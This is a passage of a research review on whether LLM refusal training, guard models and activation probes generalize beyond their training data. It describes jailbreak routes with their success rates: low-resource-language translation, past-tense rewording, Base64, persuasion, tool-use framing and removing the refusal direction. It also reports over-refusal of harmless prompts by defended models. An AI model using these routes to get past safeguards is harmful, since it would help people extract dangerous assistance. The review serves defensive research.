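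Later work has found that the datasets differ in prompt length and in the mix of harms. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), HarmBench requests average about 18 tokens, and adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset average 142. Language models wrote the WildJailbreak prompts by applying tactics seen in real jailbreaks to plain harmful requests, so the prompts are not logs of real attacks. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five open benchmarks with one another and found that they cover six clusters of harm unevenly. One benchmark concentrates on privacy and another on self-harm, so developers who choose different public datasets may be preparing for quite different attackers.

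Conversation logs give some evidence that real attacks are not generally well-crafted, which partly supports AdvBench's use of crude prompts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including two from hacking events. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Only three of 36 comparisons showed even a small difference, one of them in length. But the study identified jailbreak attempts by their toxicity scores, so an insult could count as a jailbreak while a polite, carefully disguised request for malware would count as normal. It therefore misses most of the attackers Golchin and Wetter have in mind.

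In other log studies, data cleaning removes attackers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 14,727 security and privacy prompts in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 450, a third were general questions, such as what phishing is, and 6.9% were harmful or offensive requests. The 6.9% figure doesn't measure how often people attack chatbots, because the sample took 50 prompts from each of nine topics, and the researchers had already excluded conversations flagged as toxic and prompts that opened with known jailbreak phrases. But the sample shows that people mention attacks for ordinary reasons, which would make alarming vocabulary a weak sign of malice.

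Developers can see more of what attackers do, and the attacks they report are very different from a one-sentence request. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Four in five had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the median account used Claude for 16 attack techniques. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so brief and clumsy attempts are probably underrepresented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the AI carried out or coordinated parts of the operation in most of its cyber cases, though Anthropic says it chose notable cases over typical ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who add AI to their existing routines and spread the work over several models. Each model may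 then receive only a harmless-looking fragment, whereas an AdvBench prompt states the whole aim in one line.

Even well-resourced attackers can state their aims openly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked for help editing status reports on covert operations, so one real attacker's data can contain both overt requests and clerical ones.

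By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the company introduced Production Benchmarks, which consist mostly of long conversations representative of real use. OpenAI reports that o4-mini scored 0.724 on the new benchmark for threatening hate speech, meaning that about 28% of its answers broke the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card still uses these benchmarks. OpenAI deliberately made the new set difficult, so the drop from near-perfect scores can't be read as a transfer gap.

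### The case for curated sets

A company can't publish its users' conversations, so outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's test on production data or compare another developer's model on it. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, could send identical prompts to models from three developers because their requests came from public datasets.

Curated prompts also come with labels. *SoK* (2025) pools 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with over a million harmless ones, and records whether each is an attack and where it came from. With raw logs, someone has to infer the intent, and the toxicity scores in Creo and colleagues' study show how inaccurate that can be. The pooled prompts are not independent, though, because many public datasets borrow from AdvBench and from each other. The crude prompts remain a useful minimum test, since many real attackers make overt requests and a defense that fails on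 such requests will fail against those attackers.

### From a flawed dataset to a flawed defense

AdvBench and HarmBench are mainly test sets, so the audit most directly calls published safety scores into question. Golchin and Wetter also suggest that developers' private training data relies on similar cues, because models from every developer failed on the rewritten prompts. But the models might have failed even if they had been trained on varied, realistic prompts, because disguised intent may be hard to detect.

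A dataset can look unrealistic and still train a defense that transfers. The models that Kumar, Smith and Yadav trained became much safer on benchmark prompts quite unlike their training prompts, so a visible difference between two datasets doesn't reliably predict that a defense will fail. However, those benchmarks were themselves curated, so the result doesn't show that defenses transfer to real attackers. Realistic training data doesn't guarantee transfer either, since a log of genuine attacks from one criminal group could be as repetitive as AdvBench.

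Scoring guard models on both public and newly written prompts comes closer to answering the question than auditing a dataset does, because it measures a defense. For triggering cues, the missing experiment is to train two copies of the same model, one on overt requests that contain the cues and the other on the same requests with the cues removed, and test both on attacks from a third source.

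## Refusal training tested on other languages, formats and tasks

A language model learns to read Zulu, encoded text and lists of software tools from its pretraining data, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of harmful prompts. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that many jailbreaks exploit this difference, which they called mismatched generalization. The model can process kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover, so it carries out harmful requests in those forms that it would otherwise refuse.

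Wei and colleagues' clearest example of mismatched generalization was Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 had apparently learned the encoding in pretraining, and it gave harmful answers to encoded requests. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from a second cause of jailbreaks, competing objectives, in which the attacker's wording makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Competing objectives could cause failures even on prompts just like the training data, so only mismatched generalization produces a transfer gap.

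If the hypothesis is right, the gap can widen as models improve, because a stronger model understands more kinds of input. Weak models are sometimes safe because they can't understand a harmful request. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, left encoded prompts out of their tests because their two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mostly failed to decode them and produced nonsense.

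Wei and colleagues had to guess what data OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on. Most later tests have the same limitation, so the few experiments in which researchers chose the safety data themselves deserve more weight.

### Translated requests

*Low-resource* languages are those with little digital text to train on. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of AdvBench prompts in English, but to nearly half in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several low-resource languages succeeded on about 79% of the prompts, compared with below 15% when trying several languages with more text.

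Refusal rates can still differ widely between languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that they fall from about 90% in English to 35–55% in those languages. However, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translating a request is no longer enough to get past the safeguards of the models it tested. Spreading the request over several messages worked far better, with harmful response rates between 52.7% and 83.6% in English and broadly similar rates in Afrikaans and Kiswahili. Bad machine translation had also made the models look safer than they were. Using human translators raised the jailbreak success rate by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu.

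Some models are safer outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations, each a model at a particular sampling setting. Twenty-two configurations were most vulnerable in English, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. It failed to understand only about 2% of prompts, too few to explain the difference. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, doing worst in Swahili or Javanese. In low-resource languages, answers to the same prompt also varied more between attempts, so testing each prompt once may understate what a persistent attacker can get.

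Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran one of the few tests with known training data. They started with two versions of Meta's Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other people had removed the refusals, and trained both on harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. One training set had 2,889 prompts in English, and another had that many in each of 12 European languages. The test prompts were generated the same way as the training prompts, so mainly the language changed. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

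| Safety training | 8B, English | 8B, lower-resource average | 70B, English | 70B, lower-resource average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 74.71 | 58.99 | 81.14 | 68.69 |
| English only | 0.94 | 3.29 | 0.05 | 9.06 |
| All 12 languages | 1.21 | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Most of the protection from English-only training carried over to the other languages. The transfer gap was about 9 points for the larger model and 2 for the smaller one. The larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of prompts in Slovenian. Adding the other languages to the training data nearly closed the gap for the larger model but made the smaller model's average slightly worse, despite twelve times as much data. As with the models that Kumar, Smith and Yadav trained, the new training may have partly restored refusals the models had learned earlier.

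European languages are also an easy case. According to *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on high-resource languages alone left an attack success rate of 23.39% on MultiJail, a benchmark that includes Swahili and Javanese. Adding other languages to the training reduced that rate. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) extends this approach to paired training and test data in 60 languages.

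### A refusal direction that languages share

Research on the internal states of models helps explain why so much protection survives translation. Earlier researchers had found that a single direction in these states largely controls refusal in English. To compute it, they compare the model's state h on two sets of prompts:

r = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts)

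Removing the part of the model's activation h that lies along the refusal direction r makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding r makes it refuse. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages and tried the same interventions. Removing the English direction sharply increased compliance in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance rates approaching or exceeding 90%.

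Models refuse harmful prompts more often in some languages than in others, even if the languages share a mechanism for refusal. Before any intervention, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English. A harmful prompt in Korean or Yoruba therefore produces a weaker refusal signal, though the same signal would work if it were strong enough.

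Some languages share the refusal mechanism only partly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on one Qwen model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction cut compliance in Tajik to 43%, so the shared mechanism partly works there. But after accounting for how often the model already complied, directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

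Compliance here means any answer that isn't a refusal, so the Tajik figure may include many useless answers. In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of prompts, but the attack success rate was 16%. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, counts harmful answers separately from off-target and incoherent ones, which are still failures to refuse for a developer but don't help an attacker. It finds a clear pattern by language resources only when it combines the two groups.

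### Questions in the past tense

Changing the tense of a request can defeat refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. With up to 20 rewordings per request, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. A single rewording per request raised the GPT-4o rate to 57%, so most of that increase came from the wording rather than the repeated attempts. Rewording requests in the future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude.

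Some of these answers may not be real failures, since students and journalists also ask how people committed crimes in the past. Many of the answers counted as successes on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models gave only general information. With a stricter judge, the GPT-4o figure fell from 88% to 65%. The method did worst on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because requests in those categories contain the kind of triggering cues that Golchin and Wetter describe.

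Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether more training data would fix the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured false refusals with borderline harmless requests on the same topics.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Attack success, past tense | False refusals |
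|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Retraining on the extra examples worked on requests the model hadn't seen, but a fully protected model also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The researchers think more data would improve this trade-off. They report results for the retrained models only on requests in the present and past tense, so we don't know whether the extra examples also helped with the future tense or any other rewording.

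Later evidence on rewording is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that indirect questions had little effect on GPT-4o, but the more thorough rewriting in *Intent Laundering* had a very large effect.

### Refusals when the model can act

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to decline in words. But an agent can also do harm by calling tools, which are software functions that might transfer money or open a patient's record, without writing anything objectionable. *AgentHarm* (2024) introduced a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several tool calls, with harmless stand-ins for the real tools. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% on AgentHarm without any jailbreak. On a different benchmark, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when it controlled a web browser.

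In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same AgentHarm requests under increasingly agent-like conditions to find which step reduces refusals. Telling the model it was an agent made little difference. Showing it the relevant tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even when it was told to reply in ordinary conversation, and telling it to use the tools reduced them further. From plain chat to tool use, the refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.8% to 29.5% for Qwen3-32B and from 93.5% to 78.0% for Gemma-4-12B, which had the smallest drop.

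The models still recognized harm when tools were present, since Rodríguez and colleagues could read the harmfulness of a request from the internal states. But at the same level of measured harm, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat, as if the threshold for refusal had risen. The failure in Korean or Yoruba is different, because there the model separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly.

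Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap in a way that doesn't depend on how often a model refuses in chat:

gap = (requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe tool call when tools are available) / (requests refused in chat)

The study used 384 sets of matched harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and 20 fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. The gap was 51.9% for Qwen3-14B, 28.7% for Mistral-7B, 22.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13.2% for Gemma-3-27B and 9.8% for Command R 7B. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure isn't evidence of good judgment. The requests with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the task.

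A system prompt with safety reminders narrowed the gap for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tests models that handle images, attributes part of the problem to tool results accumulating and making the original request less prominent. Repeating the request just before the final answer restored some refusals, which suggests that some of the apparent effect of tools comes from the length of the context.

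### Teaching a model to reason before it refuses

The tests so far mostly used models that companies had already trained for safety. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started from base versions of Llama 3.1, which have had no safety training, and chose the refusal data themselves. Their small training set had 800 harmful instructions with refusals and 2,500 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The large one had 5,000 harmful instructions and 30,000 ordinary requests.

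They compared ordinary refusal training with their own method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. GPT-4o receives each harmful instruction with guidelines to reason in steps, reflect on the reasoning, give it a safety score between 0 and 1, and base the final answer on that score. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and another checks that the answer is a refusal. They train on the examples that pass both checks, removing the guidelines from the prompt so that the trained model learns to reason this way without them. This training maximizes p(reasoning, refusal | instruction) instead of p(refusal | instruction), which ordinary refusal training maximizes.

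The table shows attack success rates in percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Jailbreak Chat is a collection of jailbreak prompts, Self Cipher presents requests as part of a supposed secret code, and the persuasion test surrounds the requests with arguments.

| Test | Refusal training, small set | Refusal training, large set | Refusal training, large set, best of 64 | Reasoning, small set | Reasoning, large set |
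|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful instructions | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 31.5 | 45.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Self Cipher | 50.0 | 58.0 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 66.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasion | 84.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 | 72.0 | 44.0 |

Refusal training transferred well to plain instructions, which came from different datasets than the training prompts, and badly to everything else. More data of the same kind improved results on the past tense but worsened them on the other three shifts. For the 70-billion-parameter model, more data also improved results on persuasion but worsened them on Jailbreak Chat. The larger training set had a lower share of refusals than the smaller one, 14% compared with 24%, so the extra helpful examples may have made the models more compliant in general.

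For the best-of-N column, Wang and colleagues tested whether the model has the knowledge to refuse but fails to use it. They sampled N answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful only if all of them were harmful. With 64 samples, attack success on Jailbreak Chat fell from 45.5% to 5.0%. They conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety but that ordinary refusal training doesn't consistently make the model use that knowledge.

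This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each answer independently has a probability q of being safe, the probability that all N are harmful is (1 − q)^N, which is about 0.04 for q = 0.05 and N = 64. A model that answers safely one time in twenty would therefore look 96% safe, even though a real attacker could keep the most harmful answer. Some of the safe answers could also be due to random sampling. The test shows that the model can give safe answers, but showing that it recognizes harm would also require measuring how often it refuses harmless prompts under the same sampling.

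The reasoning method is better evidence that the knowledge exists, because it used the same harmful instructions and changed only the answers. Averaged over the four shifted tests, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 16% for the smaller model and from 69% to 15% for the larger one. Reasoning alone didn't achieve this, since a version of the method without reflection or scoring had an attack success rate of 30.0% on Jailbreak Chat, hardly better than with ordinary refusals. A version with scoring sometimes gave its plan a safety score of 0.0 and then answered anyway, until the researchers trained it to state the score again and act on it.

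Persuasion remained a weakness, and so did PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly revises the prompt. PAIR succeeded 68% of the time against the smaller reasoning model. The researchers saw that most successful attempts invented a role or scenario, so they added a guideline about this to the prompt, which cut the rate to 14%. The same guideline didn't help the smaller model with ordinary refusal training, where PAIR's success rate stayed at 96%. On a Llama-3-8B that was already safety-trained, RR and LAT, two methods that work on internal states instead of written answers, did better than reasoning. Persuasion succeeded 4% of the time against RR and 2% against LAT, compared with 26% against reasoning.

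Yang and colleagues' method, Safety Chain-of-Thought, combines reasoning with more varied prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 5,000 short harmful requests using slang, dialect and different forms of persuasion. They then trained models to summarize the intent of each request, name the kind of harm and refuse. Across 26 kinds of attack, success rates were mostly close to zero for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The clearest exception was GCG, an automated search for text that defeats refusals, which succeeded 38% of the time on Mistral.

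Some of these tests were easier than they look because the styles for the rewritten prompts came from SorryBench, which also supplied the slang, dialect and persuasion tests. Translation was a new shift, and Yang and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on it. The table gives attack success rates on Llama in percent.

| Language of the request | Before | Varied prompts only | Reasoning only | Both |
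|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 38 | 25 | 11 | 3 |
| Tamil | 34 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| Marathi | 22 | 12 | 1 | 5 |

Reasoning helped more than variety in all three languages. Slang and persuasion have little to do with translation, but adding them to the reasoning data further reduced failures in Malayalam and Tamil, though not in Marathi.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Yang and colleagues came close to this when they left harmless examples out of the training data. Nearly every attack failed, but the model's scores on math and general knowledge benchmarks also fell to zero. Their full method lowered those scores by at most three points, but neither benchmark tests whether the model refuses harmless questions that look dangerous. Wang, Qin and colleagues also measured usefulness with benchmarks for general abilities, in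 their case coding, math and tool use.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for false refusals caused by two defenses against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. StruQ and SecAlign both fine-tune the model on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. This differs somewhat from training a model to refuse harmful requests, but it could teach the same kind of shortcut.

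The clearest shortcut the models learned was to refuse a task because it came second. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted refusals of each. With StruQ, Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions from the MMLU knowledge test and 90% of the second. Without the defense, it refused 0.5% and 4%. With SecAlign, Mistral refused 1.1% of the first and 89.6% of the second. Injected instructions also tend to come after the user's task, so the models had learned a real pattern in attacks, but they applied it to harmless questions too.

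The evidence on trigger words is less clear. Li and colleagues added words common in attacks to harmless prompts and report that refusals rose by up to 50 points. But the largest increases were in separate filters that screen prompts before the model sees them. Three of the four fine-tuned models refused 5 to 12 points more often than the undefended models on the same prompts, and the fourth refused slightly less often.

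They also report a topic bias, where defended models do worse on subjects missing from the defense data. With StruQ, Llama 3's average accuracy on three academic tests fell from 31.6% to 12.8%. But they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the drop could be a general loss of ability. Three of the four averages for defended models also match those from the two-question test, which suggests that the position effect accounts for much of the loss.

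### Missing coverage or a shallow rule

Researchers have two explanations for these failures. One is that the training data has gaps, which developers can fill by adding examples. The other is that the model learns a shallow rule, which the learning-theory literature calls a shortcut. In that case, adding examples teaches the model another shallow rule, which fails at the next distribution shift and makes the model refuse harmless prompts that resemble the new examples.

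Adding examples of a shift to the training data clearly works when the developer knows about the shift. A few hundred past-tense examples eliminated the past-tense failure, and prompts in other languages nearly eliminated the language gap in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But Wang, Qin and colleagues' larger dataset only added more of the original kind of data, and the models did worse on several shifts.

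Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because training on reasoning about the same harmful instructions greatly reduced failures on kinds of prompts that were still missing from the data. The most plausible account is that plain refusals are too easy to learn. A model can produce the right first words from superficial features of the prompt, but it has to work out what the request asks for in order to describe it. GPT-4o's written reasoning also gave the model extra information about harm, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model had all the knowledge it needed.

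The results on language are also evidence against a purely shallow rule. Refusals learned from English prompts mostly carried over to Czech and Latvian translations, and one internal direction controls refusal across many languages. The rule seems fairly general across the languages a model knows well, but much more fragile when a request comes with a story, an argument or a set of tools.

To separate the two readings properly, researchers would train a base model on all but one of several shifts, then measure attack success on the held-out shift and false refusals. Yang and colleagues came closest with their translation experiments, but they started from models that already had safety training and didn't test borderline harmless requests.

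Neither Rodríguez and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues retrained models to refuse when using tools, so their experiments don't show whether this simple fix works for agents. It might work well, because the models still represent the harm internally. Gupta and colleagues instead tried strengthening the refusal direction inside the models. When they strengthened it enough to stop nearly all unsafe tool calls, the models also stopped making harmless ones or produced worse text.

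## Classifiers and probes tested on datasets they never saw

An activation probe takes only minutes to train, unlike a chat model, so researchers can train many probes, leaving out a different dataset each time, and test each one on the dataset left out.

### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this test on probes that detect malicious prompts, meaning harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include AdvBench, HarmBench, instructions hidden in emails and tool results, and harmless sources such as the email archive of the energy company Enron. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17. The leave-one-dataset-out test then has five steps:

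1. Set aside one dataset, for example the Enron emails.
2. Train a probe on the other 16.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was left out.
4. Put that dataset back, set aside the next one, and train a new probe from scratch.
5. After 17 rounds, every prompt has a score from a probe that never saw its dataset. Compare the scores with the true labels.

Ordinary cross-validation also rotates which data is held out, but it splits the prompts instead of the datasets. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Each part contains prompts from nearly every dataset, so the training data includes many examples from the same sources as the test prompts.

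Cross-validation that trains and tests on the same datasets is much too easy when each dataset has its own style and only one label. Six of Fomin's 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A probe that learned "this looks like an Enron email, so it is harmless" would get every Enron email right, but the rule would be useless on anyone else's email. The probe can't learn that rule if the Enron emails are left out of training. A simple classifier given the same internal states identified the source dataset correctly 89.1% of the time, and datasets this distinct make the domain adaptation bound too loose to guarantee much.

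About a tenth of the prompts were exact copies of harmless prompts in another dataset, so a probe could still have seen some of its test prompts in training.

### How far the scores fall

Fomin's main probe reads the model's internal state at the end of the user's message. The table gives its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

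| Model | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results varied widely between datasets and models. InjecAgent is a set of prompt injections in tool results, and the probe caught 98.9% of its malicious prompts with Llama but none with the smallest Qwen model. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but 42.8% of HarmBench prompts, even though AdvBench was in the training data for the HarmBench test. When Fomin left out both datasets at once, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out one dataset can therefore still overstate a probe's performance if a similar dataset stays in the training data.

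Single-label datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training than in cross-validation.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from how Fomin combined the results. Each round trains a different probe, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports a second leave-one-dataset-out test in which this clearly mattered. For one type of probe, AUC averaged 0.844 within datasets but was 0.747 when all the scores were pooled. Developers have a similar problem, though, because they must choose a threshold before they see the attacker's data.

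AUC also overstates the remaining performance. Most prompts to a chatbot are harmless, so a detector is only usable if its false positive rate is very low. In *Latent Undertow*, the simplest probe on Llama caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate in cross-validation. On the seven left-out datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, it caught an average of 38.9%. That figure is optimistic because the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset, which requires labeled examples from it.

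Probes can fail on unfamiliar harmless data too. At a fixed threshold, all five probe designs in that study flagged more than 97% of the harmless conversations in APIGen-MT, a dataset of multi-turn tool use. The two studies share an author and many datasets, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

### What the probes had learned

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on much less varied data and got much worse results. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every model. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, paired with harmful questions from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy fell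 by 56 to 99 percentage points on AdvBench and HarmBench, and by 4 to 21 points on the harmless dataset Dolly. (The paper's text instead gives an overall range of 15 to 99 points.) In the worst cases, the probes caught fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts.

Random guessing would have caught half of them, so these probes were systematically labeling harmful prompts as harmless. This may be because the harmful training examples were questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions, while AdvBench consists of harmful instructions. A probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would produce roughly these results.

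More varied training data seems to help a lot. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15.2% or 41.7% of AdvBench prompts, depending on the training set, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8%. The comparison is rough because Fomin's training data included HarmBench and the set-ups differed in other ways.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cues their probes were using. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, classified 84% to 100% of prompts correctly on the in-distribution tests. So a classifier can score well on those tests using vocabulary alone, though this doesn't prove that the probes did.

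A more direct experiment used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in the prompts while preserving grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased them into different sentence structures, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%. This shows that the probes depended on sentence form. But they also tended to call anything unfamiliar harmless, so paraphrasing the harmful originals would have helped test whether they responded to content at all.

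Alarming vocabulary also caused false positives. In the XSTest dataset, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models themselves whether each prompt was safe. The models classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly, and almost every harmless prompt. These prompts are easy to classify because the harmful ones are overt and the harmless ones are ordinary. When Fomin asked Llama about prompt injections hidden in other text, it caught between 11% and 93% of them, depending on the wording of the question. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

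Fomin looked for shortcuts in a different way, by checking which parts of a probe depend on a single dataset. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Let w_j be the weight that a probe gives to feature j after training on all the data, and w_j(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

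r_j = minimum over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

A feature's retention is near 1 if it matters about as much whichever dataset is missing, and near zero or below if its usefulness depends on one particular dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention under 0.5 as shortcuts, which made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give shares from 14% to 56%.

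Removing the 14 shortcut features in Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the transfer gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed, among them reweighting the datasets and training the probe to ignore where a prompt came from. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst remedy removed the 16 directions in the model's internal states that best identified the dataset. It improved detection by 21 points on one set of email attacks but reduced it by 34 points on InjecAgent, so some of those directions evidently helped to identify attacks too. An instruction hidden in a tool result looks different from ordinary chat, so removing every trace of the source may also remove some evidence of an attack.

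### Guard models on newly written prompts

Outsiders often don't know which datasets a developer used to train a guard model. In Fomin's comparison, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Without knowing its training data, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the 97.4% reflects generalization.

One way around this is to write new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The public prompts came from jailbreak collections and ordinary conversations. The new ones mostly presented a request as research, corporate security work or a customer's problem. The table shows results for five of the models, in percent. The last two columns cover the public and new prompts together.

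| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 78.0 | 91.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 97.3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 65.7 |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on public prompts and the largest drop on the new ones, 57.2 points. But 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, and this difference alone lowers the accuracy of a guard model that rarely flags anything. If LlamaGuard-3-8B had caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of harmless ones in both sets, its accuracy would still have fallen from about 51% to 27%, which is nearly all of its actual drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B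 gives a drop of only 3 points, so the difference in proportions doesn't explain the other 54.

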